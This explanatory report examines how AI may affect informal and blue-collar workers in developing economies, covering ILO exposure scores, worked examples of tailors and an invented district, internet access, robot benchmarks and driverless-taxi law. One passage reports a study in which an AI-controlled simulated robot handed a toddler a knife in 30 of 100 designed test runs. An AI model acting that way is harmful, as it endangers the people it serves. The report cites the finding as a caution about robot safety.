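# AI and informal and blue-collar workers in developing economies

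## Who these workers are and how AI can change their work

Informal and blue-collar workers make up most of the labour force in developing economies. They farm, sell goods at markets, drive, build, sew, cook, clean and repair things, and most have no written contract or pension. Artificial intelligence (AI) can enter this work as advice on a phone, as a machine that does part of a manual job, or as software that assigns orders to workers. Its effect on a worker's income depends a good deal on factors other than the technology, such as whether customers buy more when prices fall and whether the worker has anything to live on while looking for other work.

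### Informal, blue-collar and vocational work

The terms "informal", "blue-collar" and "vocational" describe different features of a job. Informal employment is work without the legal and social protection of a formal job, and it includes most self-employment in poor countries. Blue-collar work is mainly manual and includes construction, manufacturing, driving, repair and cleaning. Vocational work is work in a practical trade learned through training, apprenticeship or practice.

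A mason who learned bricklaying from an older relative and works by the day for whichever contractor is hiring is informal, blue-collar and skilled in a trade. A street trader is usually informal, but few people would call buying, pricing and selling blue-collar work or a trade. A garment worker does blue-collar work whether she is formally employed in an export factory, with a contract and a payslip, or informally stitches the same collars at home for a subcontractor who pays by the piece. Making a whole garment is a skilled trade, but running one machine on a production line takes little training. A delivery rider does blue-collar work because he drives for a living, and he may have no employment contract with the large registered company he deals with every day.

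Because of cases like the rider's, statisticians distinguish the informal sector, which is a set of businesses, from informal employment, which is a set of jobs. WIEGO, a research and advocacy network for informal workers, calls it a common misconception that informal jobs exist only in informal businesses. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, found that in several countries a large share of informal jobs is in formal businesses, as the trade magazine People Matters reported. The ILO also found that nearly all dependent contractors are informal in many countries. A dependent contractor is self-employed on paper but relies on another business for work or for access to customers.

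In *AI and Semi-Formal Work*, written for the consultancy BFA Global, Ng'weno and Dahouei (2025) use "semi-formal" for workers such as couriers, mobile money agents and community health workers. By their figures, India alone has about 12 million gig workers, most of them in delivery and ride-hailing. They expect AI to help semi-formal workers soon, since these workers often own smartphones and serve companies that already have data and engineers. They expect little benefit for farmers and small shopkeepers in the short to medium term, and expect most of it to come through semi-formal workers. The World Bank is more hopeful in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It argues that very small businesses can benefit right away because AI can work through the messaging apps and social media they already use.

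### How many people this is

The ILO expects around 2.1 billion people to work informally in 2026 (Lennon, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*, 2026). The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* puts the informal share of world employment at 57.9 percent in 2025, barely different from 2015. The share is higher in poorer countries, at 90.2 percent in low-income countries and 83.4 percent in lower-middle-income ones, according to ILO figures reported by Macao News.

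Ng'weno and Dahouei put the share of workers in informal employment in Sub-Saharan Africa at roughly 85 percent, while it is nearly 90 percent in newer UN figures. For Latin America, they cite 47.6 percent for mid-2024 from an earlier ILO overview, while the ILO's figure for 2025 is 51.1 percent. Such gaps should not be read as trends, because statisticians have revised the definition of informality, and figures under the old and new definitions are not fully comparable, according to Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026). Comparisons over time should use a single series.

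Workplace size matters as much as legal status. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves, according to the World Bank. Most of these businesses are in farming, retail and hospitality. Businesses this small rarely have personnel departments, so a policy that works through those departments will miss nearly all of these workers.

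Some informal workers are also poorer than others. The OECD describes two tiers of informal workers in many countries. Those in the upper tier are more productive, possibly better skilled, and earn more, while those in the lower tier do low-productivity work. Low earners outnumber high earners. On the same building site, an informal mason with a good reputation may belong to the upper tier and the informal helper who carries his bricks to the lower.

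Lennon reports projected job growth for 2026 of 3.1 percent in low-income countries and 0.5 percent in upper-middle-income ones. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation, estimates that 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age over the next decade, and that only about 420 million of them can expect to find a job. This shortage comes from slow job creation and predates AI.

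### What informality changes

When a formal factory installs a machine and needs fewer workers, the law may require it to give notice and pay severance. Severance helps the workers and also makes the owner think about the timing. Most workers in developing countries lack these protections. The Center for Global Development estimates that up to 80 percent are in the informal sector, with no labour code, severance or mandated benefits. A contractor who buys a plastering machine can stop calling the plasterer without notice or severance. Social insurance, meaning benefits such as pensions or unemployment pay that workers earn through contributions, seldom makes up for this.

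Informal workers also leave few records, so a ministry that wants to compensate people who lost work to a machine has no payroll to consult. Researchers lack data on them too. The World Bank's survey of firms' AI use in seven countries covered only formal firms with at least five employees, so it missed the self-employed and the smallest businesses, where most people in poorer countries work. This weakens the Bank's case for optimism about very small businesses, because its adoption figures come from larger ones.

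AI can fill some of this gap. In Kenya, the mobile money service M-PESA used AI to score the creditworthiness of people with no bank history, based on their phone transactions and airtime. It targeted 18 million previously unbanked users. The World Bank cautions that such scoring widens access only if the data cover the transactions of women, informal workers and smallholders.

Training has a similar gap. The World Bank finds that employers or learners pay for most midcareer training, so a self-employed welder usually has to pay for his own. If he takes a week off to learn a new tool, he also loses that week's income.

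The largest difference is that lost work may not show up as unemployment. World unemployment was 4.9 percent in 2025, yet nearly 300 million workers live on less than $3 a day. People without savings or unemployment pay cannot afford to be unemployed for long. A garment worker whose line closes will be selling tomatoes or sewing at home within weeks, and she will still count as employed in the statistics. If she sells tomatoes, the people already selling them on that street have one more competitor and bear part of the loss.

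Trade offers a guide to this process because tariff cuts can eliminate formal jobs as abruptly as machines can. *The Distributional Impacts of Trade* describes the view that the informal sector acts as a buffer, keeping displaced workers in the labour force. But job losses in formal industries lower informal wages when capital cannot move freely, according to IZA World of Labor's *Do economic reforms hurt or help the informal labor market?* Without investment in new workshops to hire the displaced workers, more people share the same tools and customers. In Egypt, *Opening Up, Falling Behind* (2025) found that liberalisation between 1998 and 2006 had a significant effect on the pay gap between formal and informal workers.

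The unemployment rate is a poor measure of AI's effects on these workers. Data on hours and earnings are harder to collect but far more informative. *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade* (Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, 2017) tracks a broader set of outcomes after Brazil opened its markets in the early 1990s: wages, migration between regions, and movement among formal work, informal work and no work.

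### The kinds of AI

Predictive AI uses data to forecast an outcome or assign a score. It can identify a crop disease from a photograph of a leaf or estimate whether a trader will repay a loan. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text, speech, images or code, usually in response to a request. It matters to people who have never used a computer mainly because they can ask it questions in ordinary language, sometimes by voice over a basic phone. The World Bank adds a third category, agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision.

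Physical AI controls machines that act in the world, such as robots and driverless vehicles. It could lay the mason's bricks or drive the rider's route.

Algorithmic management is software that assigns, prices, monitors or ends a worker's jobs. A delivery app does this when it offers a rider an order at a fixed fare and lowers his ranking if he declines. The rider still does all the same tasks, but the app sets the terms.

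### From tasks to jobs

Economists who study technology and work usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A street trader, for example, decides what to stock, haggles, carries crates and remembers who owes money. A chatbot could help the trader choose stock and keep track of debts, but it couldn't carry the crates. The World Bank similarly points out that small business owners and farmers do skilled mental work when they choose a supplier or decide when to plant, even though most of their day is physical.

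When a machine or program takes over a task that a worker did, that is automation. When the worker keeps the task and does it better or faster with AI, that is augmentation. Automating a task need not abolish the job, or even reduce the total amount of work, because several effects follow at once:

- The **displacement effect** is the direct loss: people no longer spend hours on the task.
- The **productivity effect** works through prices. Production becomes cheaper, customers buy more, and the tasks that people still do take up more hours in total.
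- The **new-task effect**, which economists also call reinstatement, is work that did not exist before, such as running and correcting the machine.

The displacement effect reduces the demand for labour, and the other effects raise it. The model doesn't determine which is larger, so overall demand can rise or fall. The Center for Global Development notes that the number of American bank tellers kept rising for two decades after cash machines took over one of their central tasks.

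### A tailor's arithmetic

An invented example shows what determines whether AI's effect on workers is positive or negative. A market town has 100 tailors, whose customers bring their own cloth and pay only for the work. A tailor spends two hours drafting and cutting the pattern for a garment and three hours sewing and fitting it. Tailors earn $2 an hour, so a garment costs $10. Each tailor makes ten garments a week, so together they make 1,000 garments in 5,000 hours of work.

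Then a shop opens with a machine that drafts a pattern from a few measurements and cuts the cloth. The shop charges $1 per garment, and its operator, who also earns $2 an hour, spends six minutes on each. Competition among the tailors pushes the price of a garment down to $7, with $6 for sewing and $1 for cutting.

The displacement effect is two hours on each of 1,000 garments, or 2,000 hours a week. The amount of work that comes back depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Economists call demand inelastic when this number is below 1 and elastic when it is above 1. If the elasticity is a constant ε, the town now buys 1,000 × 0.7^(−ε) garments.

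Demand for school uniforms is plausibly inelastic, since a family needs only so many. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise from 1,000 to about 1,195. Demand for everyday shirts that compete with second-hand imports might be elastic. With an elasticity of 2, sales rise to about 2,040.

| Hours of work per week in the town | Inelastic demand (0.5) | Elastic demand (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 5,000 | 5,000 |
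| Displacement effect | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Productivity effect | +590 | +3,120 |
| New-task effect | +120 | +200 |
| After the machine | 3,710 | 6,320 |
| Full-time jobs, at 50 hours | 74 | 126 |

With the same machine, total work falls by a quarter in one column and rises by a quarter in the other. Total hours are multiplied by (3.1 ÷ 5) × 0.7^(−ε), where ε is the elasticity of demand, 5 is the old labour time per garment and 3.1 is the new one, including the operator's six minutes. This factor equals 1 when the elasticity is about 1.3, so the town would still have less work if demand were only slightly elastic. The labour in each garment has fallen by 38 percent but the price by only 30 percent, because part of the price now goes to the machine's owner.

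The owner's pricing therefore matters. If the town had a single cutting shop and it charged $4, what two hours of hand-cutting used to cost, garments would stay at $10 and nobody would buy more of them. The tailors would lose all 2,000 hours, and the only new work would be 100 hours at the machine.

In the inelastic case, informality spreads the loss across all the workers. A formal factory would dismiss 26 people, but in the town the same 100 people, including the few who now run the machine, share the work of 74. Unemployment does not change, but average weekly earnings fall from $100 to about $74, and probably further, because tailors with idle afternoons are likely to sew for a lower hourly rate. Customers, many of them no richer than the tailors, save $3,000 a week on the garments they were already buying. This is more than the roughly $2,600 the tailors lose, but no mechanism passes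 any of the gain to the tailors.

Elastic demand does not guarantee experienced tailors a good outcome either. Pattern-cutting is the hard part of the trade, and apprentices learn it last. The World Bank argues that when AI takes over the more expert tasks in an occupation, people with less training can enter it and do the remaining work. Suppose 40 people who can sew but never learned to cut set up as tailors. The 6,320 hours of work are then split among 140 people, about 45 hours each, and average earnings fall to $90 a week. Employment in the trade has risen by 40 percent, but the experienced tailors earn less than before.

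A tailor who gets the machine before anyone else can charge $9 while her neighbours charge $10, and fill her week with their customers, even if the town buys hardly any more uniforms. A trial that gave the machine only to her would record a large gain in her earnings, but it would miss her neighbours' losses unless it also measured their sales.

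## Estimating which jobs generative AI can reach

Economists estimate a job's exposure to AI, meaning the degree to which AI could technically do or assist with its tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. The main estimate for developing countries is an index that the ILO built with Poland's National Research Institute. It covers only generative AI, so it leaves out cloth-cutting machines and driverless taxis. A low score means that software such as ChatGPT could do little of the job, but other machines might still be able to do it.

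### How a task gets its score

Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, started from Poland's official catalogue of occupations, which lists 29,753 tasks, about nine times as many as the international classification. A score of 0 means that generative AI cannot do a task at all, and 1 means that it could do the task without a human operator. At first they had three AI models score the whole catalogue, but the models differed too much to show which one to follow. So they added human judgement in stages:

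1. They surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland about a sample of 2,861 tasks. Each person rated 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group.
2. Labour-market specialists reviewed 608 of these tasks and changed the ratings they disagreed with.
3. Two AI models compared the workers' and specialists' ratings of the 608 tasks and proposed final scores, with written reasons. The models then adjusted the workers' ratings of the other 2,253 tasks, using similar tasks from the reviewed set as a guide.
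4. With the 2,861 finished scores as examples, an AI model predicted scores for the whole Polish catalogue and for the 3,265 tasks in the international classification. The researchers checked by hand the tasks whose scores had moved most since the ILO's first index in 2023.

The global figures use the international list, which has only about eight tasks per occupation. Averages from the longer Polish list correlate closely with them (0.92).

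The workers knew less about the tasks than the design suggests. A bricklayer might have rated a printer's work, because both belong to the craft group. For 91.5 percent of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar. Half of them had never used generative AI. Craft workers gave welding an average score of 0.43, perhaps because they were thinking of welding robots. The specialists cut this to 0.05, which remained the final score.

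The specialists consistently lowered the scores of manual tasks, so the low exposure estimated for blue-collar jobs depends a good deal on their judgement. They are surely right about welding, because a chatbot can't do physical work. Office tasks are harder to score. For example, the score for estimating a household budget rose from 0.37 to 0.64 after the specialists' review, and either score is defensible.

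### From scores to categories

Each occupation gets a mean task score and a standard deviation, which measures how widely its task scores spread around that mean. The standard deviation helps separate jobs that AI could do almost entirely from jobs in which it could do only certain tasks.

Suppose a taxi driver has four tasks. Driving and cleaning the car score 0.05 each, planning routes scores 0.5 and keeping accounts scores 0.6. The mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is about 0.25. Their sum, about 0.55, is above the index's threshold of 0.5, so the driver counts as exposed despite the low mean. The ILO's actual figures for car, taxi and van drivers are similar, with a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.23.

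| Category | Mean score | Second condition | Example (mean, spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | 0.6 or more | Mean minus spread is at least 0.5 | Data entry clerks (0.70, 0.03) |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 to 0.6 | Mean plus spread is at least 0.5 | Bank tellers (0.58, 0.09) |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | Mean plus spread is at least 0.5 | Shopkeepers (0.43, 0.10) |
| Gradient 1 | Below 0.4 | Mean plus spread is at least 0.5 | Market stallholders (0.35, 0.17) |
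| Minimal exposure | Below 0.5 | Mean plus spread is between 0.4 and 0.5 | Motorcycle drivers (0.25, 0.17) |
| Not exposed | Below 0.4 | Mean plus spread is 0.4 or less | Tailors (0.15, 0.05) |

The method gives every task the same weight because neither list records how long a task takes. If the invented driver spent 90 percent of his day driving, 4 percent cleaning and 3 percent on each of the other tasks, the time-weighted mean would be 0.08 instead of 0.30. Many manual jobs include a little planning and record-keeping, so equal weights probably overstate how much of a driver's or trader's working day generative AI could take over.

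Later work treats gradients 3 and 4 as jobs at risk of automation and gradients 1 and 2 as candidates for augmentation. But the raters judged only how far AI could automate each task, not whether it could help a worker do it better. The "augmentation" label is an inference from a low or middling mean automation score across a job's tasks, some of which score high.

Vegetable growers have an exposure score of 0.18 with a spread of 0.12, which makes them "not exposed". Yet the World Bank counts farm advice among the most promising uses of AI in poor countries, so the low score is not evidence against building an advice line for farmers.

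### Counting jobs in countries with thin data

National figures also require a count of the people in each occupation. In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) combined the index with employment data for 135 countries, which hold about two-thirds of the world's jobs. The ILO describes the paper as a joint background study for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, on AI's promise for poorer countries. The researchers had surveys of individual workers for about 50 countries. For the rest, they had only tables of broader occupational groups, which might show how many people are sales workers but not how many of them work in shops or sell food on the street.

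When a country's exposure figures are missing, an algorithm picks a "donor" country that resembles it in its broad mix of occupations, internet use, region, income per person and population. Researchers then use the donor's average exposure for each group of occupations in place of the missing figures.

Suppose a fifth of the borrowing country's workers are in sales. In the donor country, 70 percent of sales workers are shop assistants, who count as exposed, and the rest are street food vendors, who do not. The borrowing country is therefore estimated to have 14 percent of its workforce in exposed sales jobs. If only half of its sales workers are in shops, the true figure is 10 percent. The algorithm does not match countries on informality, so it is likely to overestimate exposure wherever more selling happens on the street than in the donor country.

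The World Bank (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. AI could meaningfully raise productivity in another 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries and 18.7 percent in rich ones. Nearly four-fifths of jobs in developing countries fall into neither group. Developing countries have 3.6 jobs that AI could make more productive for each job at risk, compared with 1.3 in rich countries. This difference arises mostly because rich countries employ many more clerks and finance staff, while shopkeepers, drivers and sales workers are common everywhere.

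### A workforce of 100 people

The following example shows how such percentages are calculated. It applies the ILO's scores to made-up numbers of workers in an invented district of a low-income country.

| Occupation | Workers | Mean | Spread | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence crop farmers | 45 | 0.13 | 0.05 | Not exposed |
| Building labourers | 12 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Not exposed |
| Street vendors (not food) | 9 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Not exposed |
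| Domestic cleaners | 8 | 0.14 | 0.08 | Not exposed |
| Motorcycle drivers | 7 | 0.25 | 0.17 | Minimal exposure |
| Tailors | 6 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Not exposed |
| Market stallholders | 6 | 0.35 | 0.17 | Gradient 1 |
| Shopkeepers | 3 | 0.43 | 0.10 | Gradient 2 |
| Car, taxi and van drivers | 2 | 0.28 | 0.23 | Gradient 1 |
| General office clerks | 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Gradient 4 |

Thirteen of the 100 workers are exposed. The 11 stallholders, shopkeepers and car drivers are candidates for augmentation, and the two clerks are at risk of automation.

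These totals depend heavily on how survey interviewers classify informal workers. A woman selling plastic bowls by the road could be recorded as a street vendor or a market stallholder. Stallholders count as exposed, by a margin of 0.02, and vendors do not. Recording all nine vendors as stallholders would raise the exposed group from 13 to 22, while recording the six stallholders as vendors would reduce it to 7. Similarly, a delivery rider has minimal exposure if classified as a motorcycle driver, but falls in gradient 1 if classified as a package deliverer, an occupation that scores 0.37 with a spread of 0.19.

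A ministry with its own survey data should check how interviewers code street traders before it compares its country's exposure to generative AI with a neighbour's. It can also recalculate the exposure estimate, since the ILO publishes every task score.

### Who is online

Workers need internet access to use a chatbot, so Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler split exposed workers into those with and without it. They had survey answers on access for 32 countries. For 18 more, they used a statistical model to predict access from characteristics such as a worker's age, education and occupation. The model's predictions were correct 83 percent of the time.

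Accounting for internet access sharply reduces the estimates for the poorest countries. In Mali, 12 percent of jobs are exposed to generative AI, but only a tenth of the people in them are online, so just 1.2 percent of all workers are both exposed and online. Shop assistants make up 5.1 percent of employment in Guinea-Bissau and 6.7 percent in Poland. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3 percent in Guinea-Bissau.

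Workers at risk of automation are much more likely to have internet access. Among college graduates in low-income countries, 13.2 percent have jobs in the automation gradients, and 72 percent of these workers are online. Suppose that in the invented district both clerks have internet access but only two of the 11 candidates for augmentation do. Counting only workers with internet access reduces the number of candidates for augmentation from 11 to two, the same as the number at risk of automation.

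However, household internet access, which the surveys in Mali and Guinea-Bissau record, is an imperfect guide to either effect. An employer can automate a clerk's work over the office connection even if the clerk has no internet at home. A stallholder without internet access could still call an AI service from a basic phone, which the World Bank recommends for people who can't read or can't afford a smartphone. The 1.2 percent figure for Mali is a fair estimate of the share who could use a chatbot through an app today, but it is too low for voice services.

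Lack of internet access is also a much bigger constraint in some countries than in others. Across the countries with usable data, 441.8 million jobs are in the augmentation gradients, and the workers in 66.9 million of them, or 15 percent, have no internet access. That average includes rich countries where almost everyone is connected, and good data are missing for many of the poorest, so the true gap is probably larger. In Chile, access among candidates for augmentation is nearly universal, so correcting for it matters far less there than in Mali.

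### The same job title, different work

The index gives bookkeepers the same score in every country, even though those in one country may build spreadsheets while those in another copy figures into a ledger. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler checked for such differences using two surveys of what people do at work, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills and the World Bank's STEP survey, which covers towns and cities in poorer countries. The questions cover, for example, how often people read reports, use a computer or spend half an hour working out a solution to a problem.

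Across 46 countries, workers in poorer economies did fewer non-routine analytical tasks and more manual tasks than workers in the same occupations in richer economies. Generative AI mainly affects analytical tasks, so giving an occupation the same exposure score in every country overstates exposure in poorer ones. When researchers recalculated exposure from the tasks workers did in each country, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose.

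One of the two office clerks in the invented district may spend most of the day filing and copying paper. Filing and copying clerks score 0.37 with a spread of 0.17, which puts them in gradient 1. Reclassifying that clerk reduces the number of jobs at risk of automation from two to one.

The evidence for this correction is weaker than it looks because many people in the STEP countries left questions unanswered. On average, 38 percent of answers to the reading questions were missing. The researchers therefore predicted the other tasks from a question on computer use, which almost everyone answered. This assumes that computer use and analytical work are related in the same way everywhere, so a trader who works out margins in her head without a computer would look less analytical than she is. An earlier study that developed the method offers some reassurance, as it found that the predictions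 correlate strongly with the answers people did give.

The surveys also leave out farmers, and the STEP rounds date from 2012 to 2016. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler published corrected country averages but did not reclassify occupations, so they did not correct the shares of jobs at risk or open to augmentation.

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They had a language model judge whether each of 18,797 tasks was exposed in each of 124 economies, given local conditions such as machinery and digital records. In low-income economies, 43.2 percent of the judgements changed from exposed under American conditions to unexposed under local ones, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income economies. The scores depend on a model's assessment of each country's conditions, but in 11 of 12 countries held out for testing, they predicted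 the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed industry scores did.

### One dataset, two readings

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says AI "has thrown developing economies a lifeline". The job figures support this view, since the share of jobs open to augmentation is nearly as large in poorer countries as in rich ones, while the share at risk is less than a third as large. The World Bank adds that expertise is worth most where it is scarce, so a country with few agronomists or business advisers gains more from cheap advice than a country with plenty. Such a country can also adapt existing AI models without paying to build its own.

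Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler use the same index to warn that disruption may arrive before the gains. The office workers whose tasks AI could automate are already online, while many of the people it could help are not yet connected. In the invented district, Gill's argument is based on the 11 candidates for augmentation, and the warning is based on the two who are connected.

The readings differ mainly in their time frame. The World Bank also says the gains depend on governments moving quickly to close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. If they do, AI can reach the other nine workers and the gains look real. Otherwise, the clerks may lose work while the stallholders see no benefit.

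*AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, an earlier World Bank analysis of 25 countries with 3.5 billion people, argues that AI's effects will be slower and milder because of low exposure and a lack of electricity and internet access. This is plausible for most workers, but an average delay does little to protect a clerk who already has both.

Each reading also depends on an untested assumption. An employer with a connection can automate a clerk's tasks, but may not save money by doing so, because clerks' wages in poor countries are low. The 16.2 percent figure is the share of jobs with a suitable mix of task scores, and it doesn't measure whether anyone's earnings rise.

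The *Global Automation Atlas* casts further doubt on estimates that favor augmentation over automation. It directly classifies whether technology would replace workers in a task, assist them or do both, and it covers ordinary software and machines as well as AI. In every country, tasks where technology would only replace workers outnumbered those where it would only assist them, although it could do either in about half of the exposed tasks. The World Bank's ratio of 3.6 to 1 results partly from counting any job with mixed scores as a candidate for augmentation.

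In low-income countries, fewer than 3 percent of workers are in the automation gradients, meaning their jobs are at risk, but many of them hold better-paid office jobs. Such jobs brought many women into employment in today's rich countries and gave young people a first step into formal work. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler worry about a "white-collar bypass", in which AI does this work before poor countries create the jobs. A market trader's daughter would then have fewer ways out of informal work. Existing traders could also lose income if clerks who lost their jobs set up competing stalls.

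### Why older forecasts put manual jobs first

A decade ago, forecasts had the risk the other way round. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of technology experts labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. An algorithm then extended those labels to 702 occupations, based on how much each job required things they thought computers would struggle with: originality, persuasion, caring for others and working with the hands in awkward spaces. It rated jobs that needed little of these as high-risk, including many in factories, transport, shops and offices.

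The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* applied this approach to developing countries and concluded that machines were technically capable of taking over about two-thirds of jobs there. It predicted that low wages and slow adoption would reduce the effect. Many readers still concluded that factory workers and drivers would lose work first.

Frey and Osborne considered any computer-controlled equipment, including mobile robots. The ILO's later index covers only software that produces text, speech, images or code, where progress has been fastest. A review by the Centre for European Policy Studies, cited by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, covered 12 sets of exposure estimates. The generative AI estimates consistently ranked clerical, professional and managerial jobs as the most exposed, while older or broader estimates ranked lower-skilled manual jobs highest.

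The choice of experts also changed. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues chose specialists who knew how people do their jobs, because technology experts tend to overstate what machines can do in a workplace. They give the example of clothing factories, where earlier forecasts often gave garment work a high risk of displacement, but machines struggled to handle soft fabric that slips and stretches under the needle.

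The two generations of forecasts contradict each other less directly than they seem to. The older ones overestimated how soon machines would be able to handle cloth, but sewing machine operators score only 0.15 on the ILO's index partly because it leaves out robots. If AI spreads to manual tasks, those low scores won't mean the jobs are safe, and measuring their exposure will need a different kind of estimate.

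### Exposure and actual use

The index is a static snapshot of generative AI at the start of 2025. In earlier revisions, scores for some tasks, such as taking meeting notes, fell from as high as 0.9 in 2023 after two years of use showed how much human effort they still needed. Scores for web developers and financial analysts rose as the tools improved. By 2026 the World Bank was describing AI agents that carry out complex tasks on their own, so the scores for office work are probably too low by now. The score for bricklaying is less likely to need revision, because generating better text and images does not automate physical work. The index does not include jobs that AI creates.

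Countries differ much more in their use of generative AI than in their exposure to it. According to the World Bank, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025. In low-income countries the share was only 0.7 percent, and even middle-income countries were far behind, at 4.7 percent in the lower group and 5.8 percent in the upper one. These shares cover only people who are already online, so the gap across whole populations is wider still. Even so, more than half of the people using ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 lived in developing countries, because most of the world's population lives there.

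Businesses' use of AI has since grown quickly. The World Bank found that formal firms in the developing countries it surveyed had caught up with American firms in how commonly they used AI, though small firms trailed larger ones and more complex uses remained rarer. The survey left out self-employed workers such as masons and traders.

The World Bank also found that lower exposure explains only part of the lag in adoption. A country can have many exposed jobs but few people using AI in them, or the reverse. To measure use directly, a ministry could add a question to its labour force survey asking whether people used an AI tool for work in the past week. For informal workers, the answers would be more useful than refining the task scores further.

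## Judging when machines will take over manual tasks

Chatbots can't lay bricks, sew or mop, but other machines might. An employer has reason to use a machine for a manual task when it works reliably where people now do the task and costs less than they do. A ministry or union can check both conditions for a particular job with published test results and a short calculation.

### What robots can do reliably

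Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of AI that turns camera images and instructions into movements. On working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 percent of the time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial ran or whether the robot kept pace with the line.

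Those omissions make the result hard to use. At a 96 percent success rate, a robot that handles 1,000 brackets in a shift gets 40 wrong, and someone has to notice and fix each one. Errors also build up over several steps, so a robot that succeeds 96 percent of the time at each of 20 steps finishes the job without a mistake only 44 percent of the time.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is more informative about which tasks are hard. The benchmarking firm gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

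OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes, compared with 43 for the runner-up. It succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart arriving by conveyor. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. The conveyor task uses a rigid part in a predictable place, much like factory packing. Laundry is soft and lies differently each time, as does the cloth on a tailor's table.

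Even ten successes out of ten are weak evidence of reliability. A robot that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that a robot fails less than once in 100 attempts, a buyer would need to see it succeed about 300 times in a row. Simulated rooms also leave out many conditions found in a real workshop, such as dust on the camera and worn parts.

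The results of Google's tests on real robots are similarly uneven. *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, from humanoid.guide, lists success rates for a July 2026 version: 92 percent for unscrewing a light bulb, 36 percent for screwing one in and 44 percent for tying a rubbish bag. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives rates for the later version 2.5 of 93 percent for closing a toolbox and 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. A cleaning robot has to sweep and tie bags as well as do the easier tasks, so its weakest task largely determines whether a household could do without a cleaner.

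Some of AI's weaknesses at manual tasks are easy to fix. In a simulated contest in October 2026, AI models recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told them to hold it by the handles. 新智元's report on the contest, *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, also notes that the general models trailed a specialised robot model at complex actions such as opening doors and pouring.

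By late November, general language models held the top two places on a wider ranking of robot-control systems. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks across five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, and then to 43 percent in three months. Performance on precision tasks also improved sharply, after no measurable progress over the year to August 2026. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

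Past forecasts are a reason for caution about extending this trend. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, cite a South Korean minister's 2005 prediction that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. They still think general-purpose robots are coming, but their experiments show a problem that success rates don't capture. In one simulated scenario, a small Claude model controlling a robot brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this result doesn't estimate how often it would happen in a home. Still, a household that employs someone to clean and mind children would want to know about the risk.

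Anyone judging when a robot could take over a particular job should ask its maker for the number of attempts, the time per piece and how often a person stepped in, all measured in conditions like the local ones. At the current pace of progress, answers from early 2026 are already out of date.

### Driverless vehicles

Driverless taxis already operate at scale in China, a middle-income country, where the technology company Baidu reported about 3.1 million rides with nobody at the wheel in the third quarter of 2025. Such services choose which streets to cover, and their success on those streets doesn't show that a car could replace a driver in Lagos or Dhaka who takes passengers wherever they ask to go, through unmarked junctions and flooded roads.

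For now, the law matters more than the technology in deciding when driverless cars will replace India's taxi drivers. The Motor Vehicles Act of 1988 requires a vehicle to stay under its driver's "effective control". *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reports that legal commentators take this to rule out fully driverless cars. Indian taxi drivers are therefore safe from driverless competition even if the cars become good and cheap. But parliament could end that protection with a single amendment, so a drivers' union in India should probably watch transport bills more closely than driverless-car benchmarks.

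### The break-even wage

Once a machine can do a task, its cost decides whether an employer gains by using it. The break-even wage is the hourly wage above which the machine is cheaper:

break-even wage = yearly cost of the machine ÷ worker-hours it replaces in a year

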